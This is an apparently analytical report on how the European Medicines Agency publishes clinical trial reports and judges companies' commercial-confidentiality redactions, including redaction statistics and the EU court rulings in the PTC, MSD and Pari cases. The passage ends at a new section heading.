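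The agency had more requests than it could easily handle. It received fewer than 200 in 2011 and more than 800 in 2016, according to the European Ombudsman's *Decision in case 1602/2016/JAS* (2018), and the equivalent of 12.5 full-time staff dealt with them. In figures the EMA published in 2016, commercial requesters made 76% of the requests, but Ferran and Nevitt calculate that they received only 46% of the pages. Universities and other non-commercial requesters made 19% of the requests and received 52% of the pages, probably because they tended to ask for full trial reports.

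The 2018 decision concerned a researcher who had asked for 32 reports in May 2014 and had received about 22,000 pages by September 2016. O'Reilly considered around 900 pages a month reasonable for the staff available. The agency had blacked out lot numbers in the first batches, and when it later stopped treating them as confidential, it would not redo the pages it had already sent. O'Reilly agreed that redoing them would paralyse work on new requests, and she advised the researcher to apply again for the pages he needed. She found no maladministration, but she called the access rules ill-suited to giving researchers large amounts of scientific data and welcomed the EMA's move to publish reports on its own initiative.

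### Whether redacted reports are still useful

Ferran and Nevitt tried to find out whether researchers could do the same work with the reports the EMA now publishes under Policy 0070. In August and September 2017 they contacted the teams behind the thirteen papers. Everyone who replied said the analysis would have been impossible without full reports, and nobody raised a specific concern about redaction. One team had worked from redacted reports on a company's website and did not recall the redactions affecting its results.

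The same authors also said that they could not have done some or all of their work without the narratives or the lists of individual patients' data. One complained that the EMA's policy removes important information about what the adverse events were and when they occurred. Policy 0070 does not cover the patient lists. Ferran and Nevitt cite a November 2017 check for PHUSE in which Kniola found that companies had completely blacked out the narratives in most of the published reports, although the EMA's guidance had told them to anonymise the narratives and keep them in. The authors therefore had few objections to redaction in general, but many of them needed passages that companies were removing for the sake of patients' privacy, and stricter limits on commercial redactions would not restore those passages.

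All 13 papers relied on reports that the researchers had obtained before Policy 0070, so their opinions of the policy were largely guesses. The sample also included only people who had obtained the documents, understood them and published a result, which left out anyone who gave up halfway. Doshi and Jefferson were experienced requesters and open advocates of disclosure who judged their own satisfaction, and 12 requests are too few to estimate how often the EMA refuses or delays.

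A 2016 survey of Cochrane authors included researchers outside this group, but only 156 of the 7,181 people invited took part. Of those, 10% had used or requested regulatory documents and 85% had never considered it. People interested in the subject were probably more likely to answer, so the 10% figure may be too high.

Counting redactions avoids some of these problems because the count does not depend on who volunteers an opinion. Kniola's check of narratives is an early example, and the EMA publishes figures on commercial redactions. But a count treats a redacted supplier's name the same as a redacted table of results. To judge whether a redaction hides something important, a reviewer needs both the complete report and the public one, as O'Reilly had for Humira.

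## How the EMA decides what may be blacked out

When the EMA decides which commercial redactions to allow, its staff can compare the complete report with the version the company wants to publish. The agency's position is between those of the companies and the researchers. It publishes by default but accepts that a report may contain a few secrets, and it makes the company argue for each one.

The detailed rules are in EMA's *External guidance on the implementation of the European Medicines Agency policy* (2018), a manual for companies. The agency issued a new version in May 2025, but EMA's *Summary of changes to the External guidance* (2025) lists only small changes to the chapter on commercial information: updated links and a shorter form for companies to fill in. So the 2018 text is still a good guide to how the agency judges a redaction, although some deadlines have changed.

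### From invitation to publication

The procedure starts when the EMA sends the company an invitation at day 121 of the assessment, or by day 91 if the medicine is on an accelerated timetable. The invitation comes with a draft list of the documents the agency expects to publish. The company has 14 days to agree to the list or object. If it thinks a document or section falls outside the policy, it must give page numbers and reasons. If the company files more clinical documents with its answers to the assessors, the EMA updates the list and drops any versions the new documents replace.

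The agreed list settles most disputes about scope before the two sides discuss redaction. The EMA later checks the company's package against the list. If a document is missing, the EMA declares the package invalid, and the company has seven days to resubmit all of it.

The company can then ask for advice. When the agency consulted on its original procedural guidance, EFPIA and the trade group Vaccines Europe said that both sides still had a lot to learn and asked for flexible contact with agency staff. According to the EMA's questions and answers of July 2025, companies can now meet the staff before submitting anything and send sample pages with the proposed redactions marked and justified. The staff indicate which redactions they are likely to accept. This helps when the same detail appears in many documents, because the company learns early whether to prepare a justification for each one.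 The advice does not bind the agency, which still formally reviews every proposal, but the agency encourages companies to reach agreement on commercial redactions at this stage.

The company then submits a redaction proposal, which contains the reports with each proposed commercial redaction highlighted and an explanation of how it has anonymised the patients' data. For a new medicine, the company can submit it from day 181 of the assessment until 30 days after the committee's opinion. A company that withdraws its application has 60 days from when the EMA receives its withdrawal letter.

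Each document with commercial redactions needs its own justification table. For every redaction, the company gives the page and section, copies the text word for word where it can, and explains why the information is confidential. The EMA records its decision and reasons in the last two columns. At the top of the table, the company ticks a box to confirm that it has searched for the information in public sources. Covington's *EMA Publishes Proactive Disclosure Guidance* (2016), a law firm's note from when the rules were new, describes this requirement. If the company highlights a passage but does not explain it in the table, the EMA sends the proposal back. If the company claims nothing in a document as commercially confidential, the EMA does not check that document for commercial redactions.

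The review then follows a fixed timetable, which Garrido-Lestache (2024) presented to companies on the agency's behalf in *Clinical data publication overview process and timelines*.

| Latest day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The company submits a technically valid redaction proposal |
| 10 | The EMA tells the company whether the package is valid and starts its assessment |
| 47 | The EMA sends a conclusion letter with its decisions on the commercial redactions |
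| 54 | The company agrees to those decisions in writing |
| 61 | The company answers any comments on its anonymisation |
| 68 | The EMA gives its final response on the anonymisation |
| 74 | The company submits the final redacted package |
| 81 | The EMA checks the final package |
| 84 | The EMA publishes it |

The agency's staff have about five weeks to assess a package that may contain tens of thousands of pages. This is feasible for commercial redactions because staff only have to examine the passages the company has highlighted. A company that submits its proposal on the last permitted day, 30 days after the opinion, should see its reports online by day 114, six days before the publication deadline.

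The EMA and Health Canada are also trying to avoid reviewing the same reports twice. In a pilot for medicines that both are assessing at the same time, one agency reviews the redactions and both publish the result. If some documents went only to the other agency, that agency reviews any further commercial redactions the company proposes in them.

### The two conditions for a commercial redaction

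The EMA defines commercially confidential information as information that is not already public and whose disclosure could undermine the company's legitimate economic interest. The company has to make the case that both conditions are met.

To show that information is not public, the company has to look well beyond its own publications. The EMA suggests searching at least the company's website, the agency's own site, trial registries, other regulators' sites (such as those of the United States, Japan, Australia and Canada) and the scientific literature. Even if the same words have never been published, the agency treats information as common knowledge if a reader could infer it from public sources or if the company simply followed a textbook or a regulatory guideline. Much of a trial report describes how a company followed such guidelines, so under this rule the company cannot claim that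 a large part of the text is confidential.

The condition about harm covers only harm to a company's legitimate interests. A company may sell less of a medicine after doctors read about its side effects, but the agency does not accept this as a reason for redaction. It publishes adverse reactions whether or not the approved product information mentions them, including those from trials in diseases for which the company has not yet sought approval. It also rejects the argument that readers might take safety data out of context.

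In the justification itself, the EMA expects the company to do four things:

- refer clearly to the particular words or figures it wants to redact;
- explain what is innovative about them compared with common knowledge in the field;
- identify the development programme to which they relate;
- explain how their disclosure would damage the company.

The requirement to identify a programme addresses part of what O'Reilly criticised in the Humira reports. The guidance requires a company to describe the programme and show how the passage would reveal information about it. Saying that the company has not yet applied for approval of a new use is not enough. The agency warns that a company's plans are often already on its own website, and that its current trials are probably in a public registry.

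The guidance also gives eleven examples of insufficient justifications. In one, the company says only that it has not published the results in a journal. In another, it quotes the exception for commercial interests in the Access to Documents Regulation without applying it to the text it wants to redact. In others, it claims that the information would give competitors a substantial advantage, or that it spent a lot of time and money on its methods. Some of these claims may well be true, but the agency rejects them because they would fit almost any passage in almost any report.

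### What the agency rejects and what it may accept

The EMA gives one of five reasons when it rejects a redaction:

- the information is already public;
- it is common knowledge;
- its disclosure is in the public interest;
- the justification is too vague;
- the justification does not match the text.

When the agency relies on public availability or common knowledge, it has to cite a source. The company can then check the agency's reasoning, which is fair given how much explanation the agency demands from the company.

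The agency illustrates the public-interest reason with a long list of examples, based on redactions that companies had often proposed when someone requested a document. On the clinical side, it will normally publish the endpoints (the outcomes a trial measures), the reasoning behind the sample size, the protocol and its amendments, the statistical methods, and the results for drug concentrations in the blood. It also publishes details such as the names of contractors, the countries where the trial took place and the lot numbers of the medicine.

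The EMA had allowed AbbVie to black out several of these items in the Humira reports. The 2018 guidance also tells companies not to redact regulators' advice if it relates to the approved use, although the agency had removed such advice from PTC's report. PHUSE wants to protect exploratory endpoints in early trials, but the EMA thinks readers need them to understand a published report.

The guidance is ambiguous about whether the public-interest reason can apply to commercially confidential information. It places the reason under the heading of information that the EMA does not consider commercially confidential. But when the agency rejects a redaction as common knowledge, it states in its standard reply that the information is not commercially confidential, and it leaves that statement out of its standard reply on public interest. There it says only that readers need the information to understand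 how the company ran the trials, how reliable the results are, how well the medicine works or why the committee reached its opinion. The agency could apparently use this reason even for a passage that meets both conditions of the definition. O'Reilly wanted the agency to weigh the public interest against the harm for each redaction, and by using the list, the agency does some of that weighing in advance, by type of information.

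An annex to Policy 0070 lists information that may be confidential, including the rationale for developing the product, detailed information on laboratory tests, the development of the protocol, exploratory endpoints and the background to the sample size. Under the guidance, a company can propose a redaction only if the information is in the annex and is not on the list of things the agency always expects to publish. Exploratory endpoints and, more or less, the sample size are on both lists, so the annex protects less than it seems to. Until 2025, companies had to cite the relevant annex category in a column of the justification table, but the agency has since deleted that column.

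In 2023, Quigley told companies that the EMA had accepted redactions in the reports on COVID-19 medicines only for detailed information on manufacturing and laboratory tests and for candidate products that the companies had stopped developing. The redactions were in the protocol and in the overview and summary sections.

The redactions about abandoned candidates are harder to judge. A competitor can save money by learning which candidates failed, so disclosure can hurt the company. But other scientists can also learn from the failures, and might avoid testing a similar product on people. Whether the agency's decision was reasonable depends on how much the companies removed, which the public cannot see.

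The EMA also tells companies to mark individual words and figures, and discourages them from blacking out whole pages, sections or tables when only part of the content is sensitive. If a dose is confidential, for example, the company may hide the number but must leave the unit of measurement. Narrow redactions make the justification easier to test, because the company has to say what a competitor would gain from that particular number.

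### A weak and a sufficient justification

The guidance does not include a model of a good justification, but its requirements are specific enough to construct one. Suppose that a company has developed an antibody medicine. In a blood sample, some of the antibody is attached to the protein it targets, and the laboratory has to separate the two before it can measure the concentration. The trial report contains this invented sentence:

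> The laboratory treated each sample with compound R for 12 minutes at 4 °C to release the antibody from its target.

The company wants to redact the whole sentence and gives this justification:

> This test is our intellectual property. We invested years of work and considerable resources in it, and its disclosure would harm our competitive position.

The EMA would probably reject the redaction as insufficiently justified. The company has not said which part of the sentence is new or how a competitor could use it. It has also tried to hide the purpose of the treatment, which any specialist would know.

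A second attempt asks for less and explains more:

> We propose to redact only the name of the compound, the time and the temperature. Published methods use acid to release the antibody, but the acid destroys some of it. Our treatment avoids this loss. We searched the literature, patent databases, trial registries and regulators' websites and found no description of the treatment. We also use it to test a second antibody, which is now in a phase 2 trial for asthma. Two competitors are developing antibodies against the same target. With these three details they could copy our method and save several months of laboratory work.

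This has a good chance of success. The company addresses both conditions, and the agency can check several of its claims by searching the literature and looking up the asthma trial. Readers would still learn from the published sentence that the laboratory treated the samples to release the antibody, and they would still have the general description of the test, its accuracy figures and all the concentrations it produced. They could not repeat the treatment exactly, which matters to another laboratory but much less to someone who wants to know whether the medicine works.

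Even so, the agency has to take some things on trust. It can more easily confirm that the second antibody exists than that a competitor would save several months. Small changes in the facts could also change the outcome. The agency would reject the redaction if one of the company's scientists had described the treatment on a conference poster, because the information would already be public. It would also reject it if compound R were a standard reagent that textbooks recommend for this purpose, because that would be common knowledge. If the company also tried to redact the figures on the test's accuracy, the agency would refuse because they are on the list of information that readers need. And if the company had copied a justification about manufacturing from another table, the agency would reject the redaction because the explanation did not match the text.

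### How many redactions the agency accepts

The EMA's figures suggest commercial redactions are rare in the published reports. Quigley's *EMA Clinical Data Publication (CDP)* gives detailed counts for the first year of publication, and her 2023 presentation gives similar ones for the COVID-19 medicines.

| | First year (October 2016 to October 2017) | COVID-19 medicines (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures published | 54 | 46 |
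| Procedures in which the company proposed commercial redactions | 28 (52%) | 7 (15%) |
| Procedures in which the EMA accepted any | 19 (35%) | 3 (7%) |
| Pages published | 1,308,244 | 206,771 |
| Pages with accepted commercial redactions | 134 (0.01%) | 21 (0.01%) |

Sources give different acceptance rates for the first year because they count different things. The EMA announced that it had accepted 24% of the redactions that companies proposed, which is the best measure of how often a company succeeds in redacting a particular passage. RAPS's *EMA Report Clinical Data Published on 50 Medicines*, a news article from a society of regulatory professionals, gave 33%, which is the share of documents with proposed redactions in which the agency accepted at least one (48 of 145). By procedure, the share is 68% (19 of 28), so most companies that proposed redactions still protected some information.

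According to Quigley, the EMA rejected redactions in the COVID-19 procedures because the information was already public, often in the agency's own assessment report or the product information, or because the justification was insufficient. The first reason shows that the company had nothing to protect, but the agency can reject a redaction for the second reason when the company has a real secret and explains it badly. A low acceptance rate therefore does not prove that companies were claiming secrets they did not have.

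Even a serious redaction would barely change the percentage of pages redacted, because trial reports contain thousands of pages of tables that companies have little reason to redact. Where the agency accepted redactions, they affected about seven pages per procedure in both periods. That is still very little, but it gives a better idea of what a reader of one of those packages would encounter. The page counts also exclude everything companies removed to protect patients' privacy, which is a much larger category in many reports.

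Some information never gets as far as a redaction proposal. A company that receives discouraging advice before submission may drop a redaction, and the formal figures probably miss this. PHUSE and Mulryne advise companies to keep confidential information out of their documents, and Stephen Bamford of the drug company Janssen called this the safest course, according to Pink Sheet's *Protecting CCI And Partnership Submissions For EMA’s Clinical Data Publication Policy*. If many companies follow this advice, the number of redactions will fall without the public learning any more.

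Between the two periods, the share of procedures in which companies proposed commercial redactions fell from 52% to 15%. This may be because companies learned what the agency would accept. But the later figures all concern medicines for one disease, developed under intense public scrutiny, and much of the information about them was already public. Companies might behave differently with an ordinary cancer drug.

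Figures since the restart in September 2023 would be the best test, but there appears to be no comparable public breakdown. Before the restart, Quigley told companies that the agency did not expect to see any commercially confidential information in clinical documents. That may have discouraged companies from proposing redactions, but nobody outside the agency can tell without the counts.

### When the company disagrees

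Most disagreements should be resolved during the review. If a justification is unclear, the agency can ask the company for more detail, sometimes by telephone. It rejects the redaction if the company does not answer within a reasonable time. After the conclusion letter, the company has seven days to agree to the decisions in writing.

A company that still objects can go to the General Court. It asks the court to annul the agency's decision and, because a judgment may take years, it also applies for interim relief, a temporary order that would keep the disputed passages confidential in the meantime. The EMA's questions and answers set out what happens to the reports:

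1. The company submits a partial final package, redacted according to its own views. In the cover letter it lists the page and line of each disputed redaction.
2. The agency publishes this version.
3. The court decides on interim relief.
4. The company submits a new package that follows the court's decision, and the agency replaces the version on its website.

Readers therefore get all of the undisputed text while legal arguments over the rest continue. In the Humira case, the interim order delayed the whole release. The newer arrangement delays only the passages that the company has already had to give a specific reason for redacting.

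It also gives the company some control over timing, because applying for interim relief keeps the disputed text off the website until the court rules on the application, even if the company's case is weak. The cost of litigation and the need to identify every disputed line probably deter companies from applying over trivial redactions.

The decision on interim relief can matter more than the final judgment. If the court refuses it, the agency can publish the disputed passages, and a company that wins its main case years later cannot undo the disclosure. If the court grants it, the passages may stay hidden until the case ends, by which time researchers may have lost interest. The court has to choose between these risks before it has fully examined whether the information is confidential.

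HMA/EMA (2024), joint guidance from the EMA and the national medicines agencies, covers confidential information across the whole application dossier, including the parts that Policy 0070 leaves out. In its comments on the draft, EFPIA asked whether a company that disagreed with the redactions could seek annulment and interim relief, as it can under Policy 0070.

### Unpublished decisions

The EMA does not publish its conclusions on commercial redactions. It tells companies to leave the completed justification tables out of the final package, so readers can see that text was blacked out but not why the agency allowed it. The anonymisation report does appear on the website.

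The agency demands a specific reason for every redaction but withholds that reason from the people the redaction affects. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether it treats companies consistently, or whether it tested a claim about a future product as O'Reilly recommended. The guidance is meant partly to help the public understand which redactions the agency typically accepts, but it describes them only in general terms. Companies also cannot learn from the agency's decisions on their competitors' proposals.

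The agency does not give a reason for the rule in its questions and answers, but an obvious one is that publishing a justification table in full would defeat the purpose of the redaction. The table normally contains the redacted text word for word, followed by an explanation of what a competitor could do with it.

This is a good argument against publishing the whole table, but the agency could publish part of it. For the antibody test, it could state that the redacted words describe a laboratory method, that the company uses the method in another development programme, and that the agency found no public description of it. None of this would help a competitor much. The work would be manageable, because the agency accepted commercial redactions on only 134 pages in the first year. There is even less reason for secrecy about rejected redactions, since the text becomes public and the agency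 would only need to add why it rejected the claim.

A reader who suspects that a redaction hides something important can request the passage under the Access to Documents Regulation. The EMA tries to treat redactions consistently under both policies, so a request made soon after publication may well fail. A later request has a better chance because commercial information loses value over time. For this reason, the agency reassesses commercial redactions when a company submits an already published report with a new application. Otherwise, the reader has to ask again, without knowing which development programme the redaction protected or whether the company has since abandoned it.

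## Whether a whole report can be presumed confidential

A company that wants to stop the EMA from releasing a trial report can object to particular passages or argue that the agency must withhold the whole report. In the main court cases, the companies sought to protect the whole report by relying on a general presumption of confidentiality, a legal rule that lets an EU institution refuse to release an entire class of documents without examining each one.

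The EU courts developed this rule for other kinds of files, as the General Court explained in its judgment on PTC's report. When the European Commission investigates a suspected cartel, for example, companies must give it sensitive information, and competition law restricts who may see the file. Those restrictions would be useless if anyone could get the same papers through a request under the Access to Documents Regulation. The courts therefore let the Commission presume that releasing the papers would harm the companies' commercial interests. A requester can still try to show that a particular document falls outside the presumption.

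Drug companies wanted the same protection for the documents in a marketing application. If they had succeeded, a company would not have needed to say which parts of its report were secret, and a researcher would have had to argue for an exception without having read it.

### Two cases that ended without a ruling

AbbVie, which sued over the Humira reports, was one of two drug companies that took the EMA to court in 2013. The other, InterMune, also won an interim order from the General Court and lost it on appeal to the Court of Justice later that year. According to Röttger-Wirtz, both cases were settled out of court.

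No court decided whether the companies were right about confidentiality. A judge can grant an interim order without settling the legal question. PTC later cited the AbbVie order as support for a general presumption of confidentiality, but the General Court answered that an interim order was no basis for inferring one.

### Three requests from competitors

In 2015 three more companies sued, and they continued to a judgment. In each case a competitor had asked for the documents.

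| Company | Who asked, and for what | What the EMA redacted | What the company argued |
|---|---|---|---|
| PTC Therapeutics | A drug company, for the report of the main trial of Translarna | Discussions with the US regulator about the protocol, batch numbers, materials and equipment, exploratory assays, the method for measuring the drug's concentration, and dates that could identify patients | The law presumes the report confidential, and the report is worth more than the sum of its parts |
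| MSD Animal Health and its affiliate Intervet | A competitor, for toxicology reports on the veterinary medicine Bravecto | Some passages | The law presumes the reports confidential, and they reflect regulatory knowledge and an innovative approach to study design |
| Pari Pharma | Novartis, for reports comparing Pari's medicine Vantobra with its own TOBI Podhaler | The two sides disagreed about how much to redact | The sensitive parts belong to a line of argument that forms an inseparable whole with the public parts |

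The Pari case was unusual because the documents recorded the regulator's own assessment. Novartis's TOBI Podhaler had market exclusivity as a medicine for a rare disease, so Pari could sell a similar medicine only if it was clinically superior. The EMA's scientific committee found that Pari's Vantobra was. Novartis was challenging Vantobra's authorisation and wanted to see the reports on similarity and superiority. Its motive was obviously commercial, but an independent expert would have needed the same reports to check whether the EMA had applied the exception correctly.

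The General Court suspended the release of the documents in all three cases. In PTC's case, a competitor had asked for the report in July 2015, and the EMA had agreed to release it that November. The EMA appealed against the suspension and lost in March 2017, so the report stayed confidential while the General Court heard the case. PTC lost in February 2018, but its challenge had by then delayed the report's release by more than two years.

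### Why the General Court refused a presumption

The General Court decided all three cases on 5 February 2018 and gave much the same reasons in each. It started from the rule that an institution normally has to examine every document someone requests. A general presumption of confidentiality is an exception to that rule, so the court interprets it narrowly. If only part of a document is confidential, the institution must release the rest.

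The court then compared marketing applications with the files that judges had allowed to be presumed confidential. Those files all belonged to administrative or judicial proceedings that were still under way, and the presumption protected the proceedings from outside interference. The Commission had authorised Translarna on 31 July 2014, almost a year before the competitor requested the report, so releasing the report could no longer disrupt the authorisation procedure.

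The legislation also differed, because competition law limits access to the Commission's files, while the regulation that governs the EMA expressly applies the Access to Documents Regulation to the agency's documents. In *Deza v ECHA* (2017), the General Court had relied on a similar difference when it refused to infer a presumption from the EU's chemicals legislation.

PTC argued that the drug legislation contains its own rules on disclosure. The legislation requires the EMA to publish its public assessment report, the official product information and the patient leaflet, after removing commercially confidential information. PTC said the legislature had thereby decided how much the public should see. The General Court replied that these documents are only the minimum the agency must publish without a request, and that they do not limit what people may ask for. It also noted that the legislature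 wanted information on refused and withdrawn applications to be public. The Clinical Trials Regulation did not apply to the case, but the court took it as further evidence of the legislature's intentions, because the regulation treats study reports as public in principle once a medicine is authorised.

This answer is convincing because a list of documents that an agency must publish does not imply that everything else is secret, especially when the same law refers people to a general right of access.

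PTC also relied on the exception in Article 4(3) of the Access to Documents Regulation, which protects decisions that an institution has yet to make. Translarna had only a conditional authorisation, which the Commission can grant for a medicine that addresses an unmet need before the clinical data are comprehensive. PTC said that the decision on a full authorisation was still pending and that a competitor might use the report to lobby the EMA. The court held that the conditional and full authorisations are separate decisions based on different tests. The report described a completed study and had served its purpose in the first decision. In any case, anyone can send the EMA relevant scientific information, even after a full authorisation.

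### What a company has to prove

Without a presumption, a company can still try to prove that a passage, or even an entire report, is confidential. It must show that disclosure could specifically and actually undermine its commercial interests, and that this risk is reasonably foreseeable and not purely hypothetical.

Whoever relies on the exception therefore has to show how disclosing the text would cause harm. Showing that a document concerns a company's business isn't enough, because nearly everything in a marketing application does. According to the General Court, the exception can protect, for example, business strategies, commercial relations and information that reveals a company's expertise.

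PTC wanted the whole report withheld, so it had to show that all the data in it were confidential. Its vague claim about the value of the report as a whole did not show this.

The court rejected MSD's claim about innovative study design. The EMA pointed to the EU and international guidelines behind the toxicology tests, and MSD produced no scientific evidence that the reports contained anything unique and important to its strategy. The cost of the studies didn't persuade the court either, since every drug company has to pay for such tests.

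In Pari's case, the court held that merely compiling public studies does not create confidential information. A company may have a valid claim if it adds something of value, such as a new scientific conclusion or an inventive strategy.

Röttger-Wirtz concluded that the "age of broad and unsubstantiated claims to commercial confidentiality is over". She wondered what would still qualify as confidential, because the court set a demanding standard of proof without listing the kinds of information that meet it. She expected companies and the agency to keep arguing until more cases clarified the standard.

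Lawyers who advise the industry found the standard too strict. A commentary by the law firm Sidley, *Transparency vs. Confidentiality of Commercially Sensitive Information* (2019), described an "erosion" of commercial confidentiality. It also reported that two Swiss courts had taken the same position as the General Court in disputes with the Swiss medicines regulator, although neither cited the General Court's judgments.

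### Advocate General Hogan's contrary view

PTC and MSD appealed to the Court of Justice. On 11 September 2019 Advocate General Gerard Hogan advised the court to set aside both judgments. He thought the General Court should have recognised a general presumption of confidentiality and should have found that releasing the reports would harm the companies' commercial interests.

Hogan based much of his reasoning on the duty in Article 39(3) of the TRIPS agreement to protect test data against unfair commercial use. The EU grants exclusivity for this purpose, but this has no effect in other countries. According to Kelly and Ewert, whose law firm represented both companies, Hogan thought the General Court had not ensured that disclosure would leave the companies' exclusivity intact elsewhere.

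According to Pinsent Masons' *'Flood' of disclosure of clinical study reports curbed for now*, an article from another law firm, he believed that the data would lose protection in countries such as Australia, Brazil and China once they were public. If he was right about those countries' laws, publication in the EU would remove the legal barrier to foreign competitors relying on the data.

Hogan also disagreed with the General Court about what makes a report valuable. The court had asked whether PTC's methods were new. He emphasised that the report was the product of years of research and an investment of several hundred million US dollars. In his view, it would give a competitor a considerable advantage, even if the competitor still had to run its own trials and wait for PTC's market exclusivity to expire. Applied Clinical Trials' *Who Has the Right to See Clinical Trial Data?* quotes his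 observation that the requester "is or might be a competitor".

On this point he identified a weakness in the General Court's reasoning. A company can use textbook methods and still obtain results that nobody else has. Article 39(2) of TRIPS protects information that is secret and commercially valuable, whether or not it is inventive. The fact that PTC followed published guidelines therefore does not show that its unpublished results were worthless to a competitor.

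But the argument from cost is far too broad. Almost every large trial is expensive, so almost every trial report would be confidential, even though the legislature made the EMA's documents subject to the general right of access. A court also cannot infer from a trial's cost how much the company would lose if others read the report. His argument about other countries avoids this problem, but it depends on each country's rules.

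Hogan disagreed with the companies on some points. He agreed with the General Court that a conditional authorisation is a final and separate decision, and he accepted that the EMA could examine a report individually instead of using the presumption. He wanted the General Court to look at the documents again in light of his reasoning, and did not ask the Court of Justice to declare them permanently secret. Kelly and Ewert still expected that a presumption would make it harder for the agency to justify finding that particular data were not confidential.

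### The Court of Justice's answer

On 22 January 2020 the Court of Justice dismissed both appeals. It had not previously ruled on access to documents from marketing applications, according to its press release, *The Court confirms the right of access to documents* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2020).

The court first held that an institution may use a general presumption of confidentiality but never has to. It may always examine the documents individually, as the EMA did before redacting parts of both reports. A presumption is an administrative shortcut for handling requests, and a company has no right to insist on it.

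This was enough to defeat the claim for blanket protection, and it matched what Hogan had said about the agency's discretion. The companies therefore had to win on his other point, that disclosure would harm their commercial interests.

The court disagreed with him here because of the evidence. A company that opposes disclosure must explain how access to the data could specifically and actually harm it. A general warning about misuse is not enough. The company must identify the passages at issue precisely and describe the "nature, purpose and scope" of the data in enough detail for a judge to understand how disclosure would cause concrete and reasonably foreseeable harm.

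*Third-party Access to Documents of the EU Medicines Agency* (Stockebrandt, 2020), an analysis for the German think tank Centre for European Policy, points out two ways in which the court was more sympathetic to companies. The court accepted that a competitor might use some data to obtain authorisation more easily outside the EU. It also held that the severity of the harm is irrelevant, whereas the General Court had said that disclosure must "seriously undermine" commercial interests. A company may therefore succeed by proving a modest loss, if it can trace the loss to particular data.

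The Court of Justice also required the company to present its evidence before the EMA decides. Judges assess the decision on the information the agency had at the time, so the companies could not repair their cases with witness statements submitted afterwards. PTC had refused to mark individual passages, and MSD had not identified the relevant ones even by the time its case was before the General Court.

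This rule gives companies a strong reason to specify from the start which information is confidential. A company that claims the whole report may end up with only the redactions the EMA makes on its own. In PTC's case, the agency had redacted several kinds of information without the company's help, and those redactions remained.

The companies also argued that releasing the reports during the exclusivity period would disrupt the EMA's decisions on future applications for generics. The court rejected this because a later application for a generic would begin a separate procedure, and the procedures for the original medicines had ended before anyone requested the reports. The General Court had rejected PTC's argument about conditional authorisation for much the same reason.

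Health Action International, which campaigns for access to medicines, welcomed the result in its commentary *A busy week at the Court of Justice*. The group had feared that Hogan's opinion could undo years of work on the transparency of trial data. The EMA took the judgments as confirmation that transparency is the rule and that it should interpret exceptions narrowly.

### Criticism of the judgments

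Stockebrandt accepts the aim of greater transparency but considers the burden on companies disproportionate. A marketing application is already long and expensive to prepare. Companies also have little time to respond to a request, so they have to work out in advance which of their data are sensitive and how a competitor might use them. He argues that the court recognised the danger of misuse but did too little about it, and he wants the legislature to provide better protection.

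His figures show that the danger is plausible. The EMA received 822 requests for documents in 2018, and about 47% of the requesters were pharmaceutical companies.

But PTC's case is a poor example of an excessive burden. The EMA told PTC about the request on 13 October 2015 and decided on 25 November. In those six weeks PTC received an extension and replied twice, but it proposed no redactions. The company also knew the report better than the agency or the court did. A small company answering several requests at once might have a stronger complaint, and so might one that needs to predict how a foreign regulator would treat its data.

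*We Can Only Presume* (2021), an academic case note on the two judgments, also criticises how the courts have dealt with presumptions. Its full title describes the relationship between presumptions and commercial interests as "shrouded in mist". The note observes that in *ClientEarth v Commission* (2018), the Court of Justice declined to endorse the existence of special access rules as a criterion for recognising a presumption. Yet the General Court had relied on the lack of such rules when it rejected PTC's claim earlier that year.

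The 2020 judgments did little to clear this up. The Court of Justice held that the EMA was free to examine each report, so PTC and MSD lost on this point whether or not a presumption was available. If the EMA refused to release trial reports as a class, a requester could cite the General Court's finding that no presumption exists. But the EMA could reply that the Court of Justice called a presumption optional and decided the appeals on that basis.

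### When the public interest outweighs a commercial secret

The exception for commercial interests does not apply when there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. But the two interests need to be weighed only after someone has shown that disclosure would harm a commercial interest, so no weighing is needed if the information is not confidential.

PTC complained that the EMA had not weighed confidentiality against the public interest in disclosure. It argued that the agency had to prove an overriding public interest because it was the one that wanted to disclose the report. In PTC's view, weighing the interests properly would have favoured secrecy, because the public assessment report already gave people adequate information about Translarna. The General Court found it unnecessary to decide either point, because the EMA had already redacted the only confidential passages and did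 not need a public-interest reason to release the rest.

Röttger-Wirtz notes that the court in Pari suggested pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of a medicine's safety once patients are using it, as a possible overriding interest. She adds that EU judges have generally been reluctant to find one. In a 2015 case, the environmental group ClientEarth argued that citizens needed to know whether national laws complied with EU environmental law. The Court of Justice found this appeal to transparency and democracy too general to outweigh the reasons for refusing disclosure.

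Emily O'Reilly's view that public health should always come before commercial interests therefore goes well beyond the case law. A researcher would probably need to connect the confidential passage to a particular and pressing concern. This is difficult without being able to read the passage, although a careful description of the surrounding text may help.

Suppose, for example, that the EMA still treated batch numbers as confidential, and doctors suspected that one batch of a medicine was causing an unusual reaction. A researcher investigating the reaction would have a specific safety reason to request the batch numbers, and so a stronger claim than someone who asked for them only because trial reports ought to be public.

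PTC sued because it wanted more of its report kept secret, and the competitor that had requested the report was not a party to the case. The judges therefore ruled only on the text that the EMA wanted to release, and no court considered whether the agency had been right to remove the batch numbers or anything else. To get a ruling on whether the EMA redacts too much, a requester would have to challenge a partial refusal, and few researchers have the money or time for that.

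### What the cases left undecided

All three 2018 judgments concerned requests made after the EMA had finished its assessment, so they do not settle whether the agency could presume documents confidential during an assessment. In PTC's case, the General Court left open whether the need to protect an ongoing procedure could justify such a presumption for marketing applications, because the procedure had already ended.

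Conditional authorisations have to be renewed every year, and PTC told the Court of Justice that releasing the report could interfere with those renewals. The court did not consider the argument because PTC had failed to raise it before the General Court, so another company could still try it.

The courts also ruled only on releasing documents on request, and none of the companies was challenging Policy 0070. Röttger-Wirtz thinks the General Court's reasoning also supports publication on the agency's own initiative. The policy lists the factors the agency considers when judging confidentiality claims, including competition in the market, approval in other countries and the novelty of the clinical development. She finds these factors largely consistent with the judgments.

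A company could still argue in court that publication under Policy 0070 differs from release on request. The Access to Documents Regulation obliges the EMA to release a document unless an exception applies, while Policy 0070 is the agency's own choice, so the company could argue that a general duty of transparency doesn't authorise the agency to publish entire reports unasked. It could also argue that putting a report on a website, where anyone can register to read it, makes misuse more likely than sending it to one person. The EMA could reply that the website has terms of use and that a document sent on request has none.

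## Delaying publication or blacking out passages

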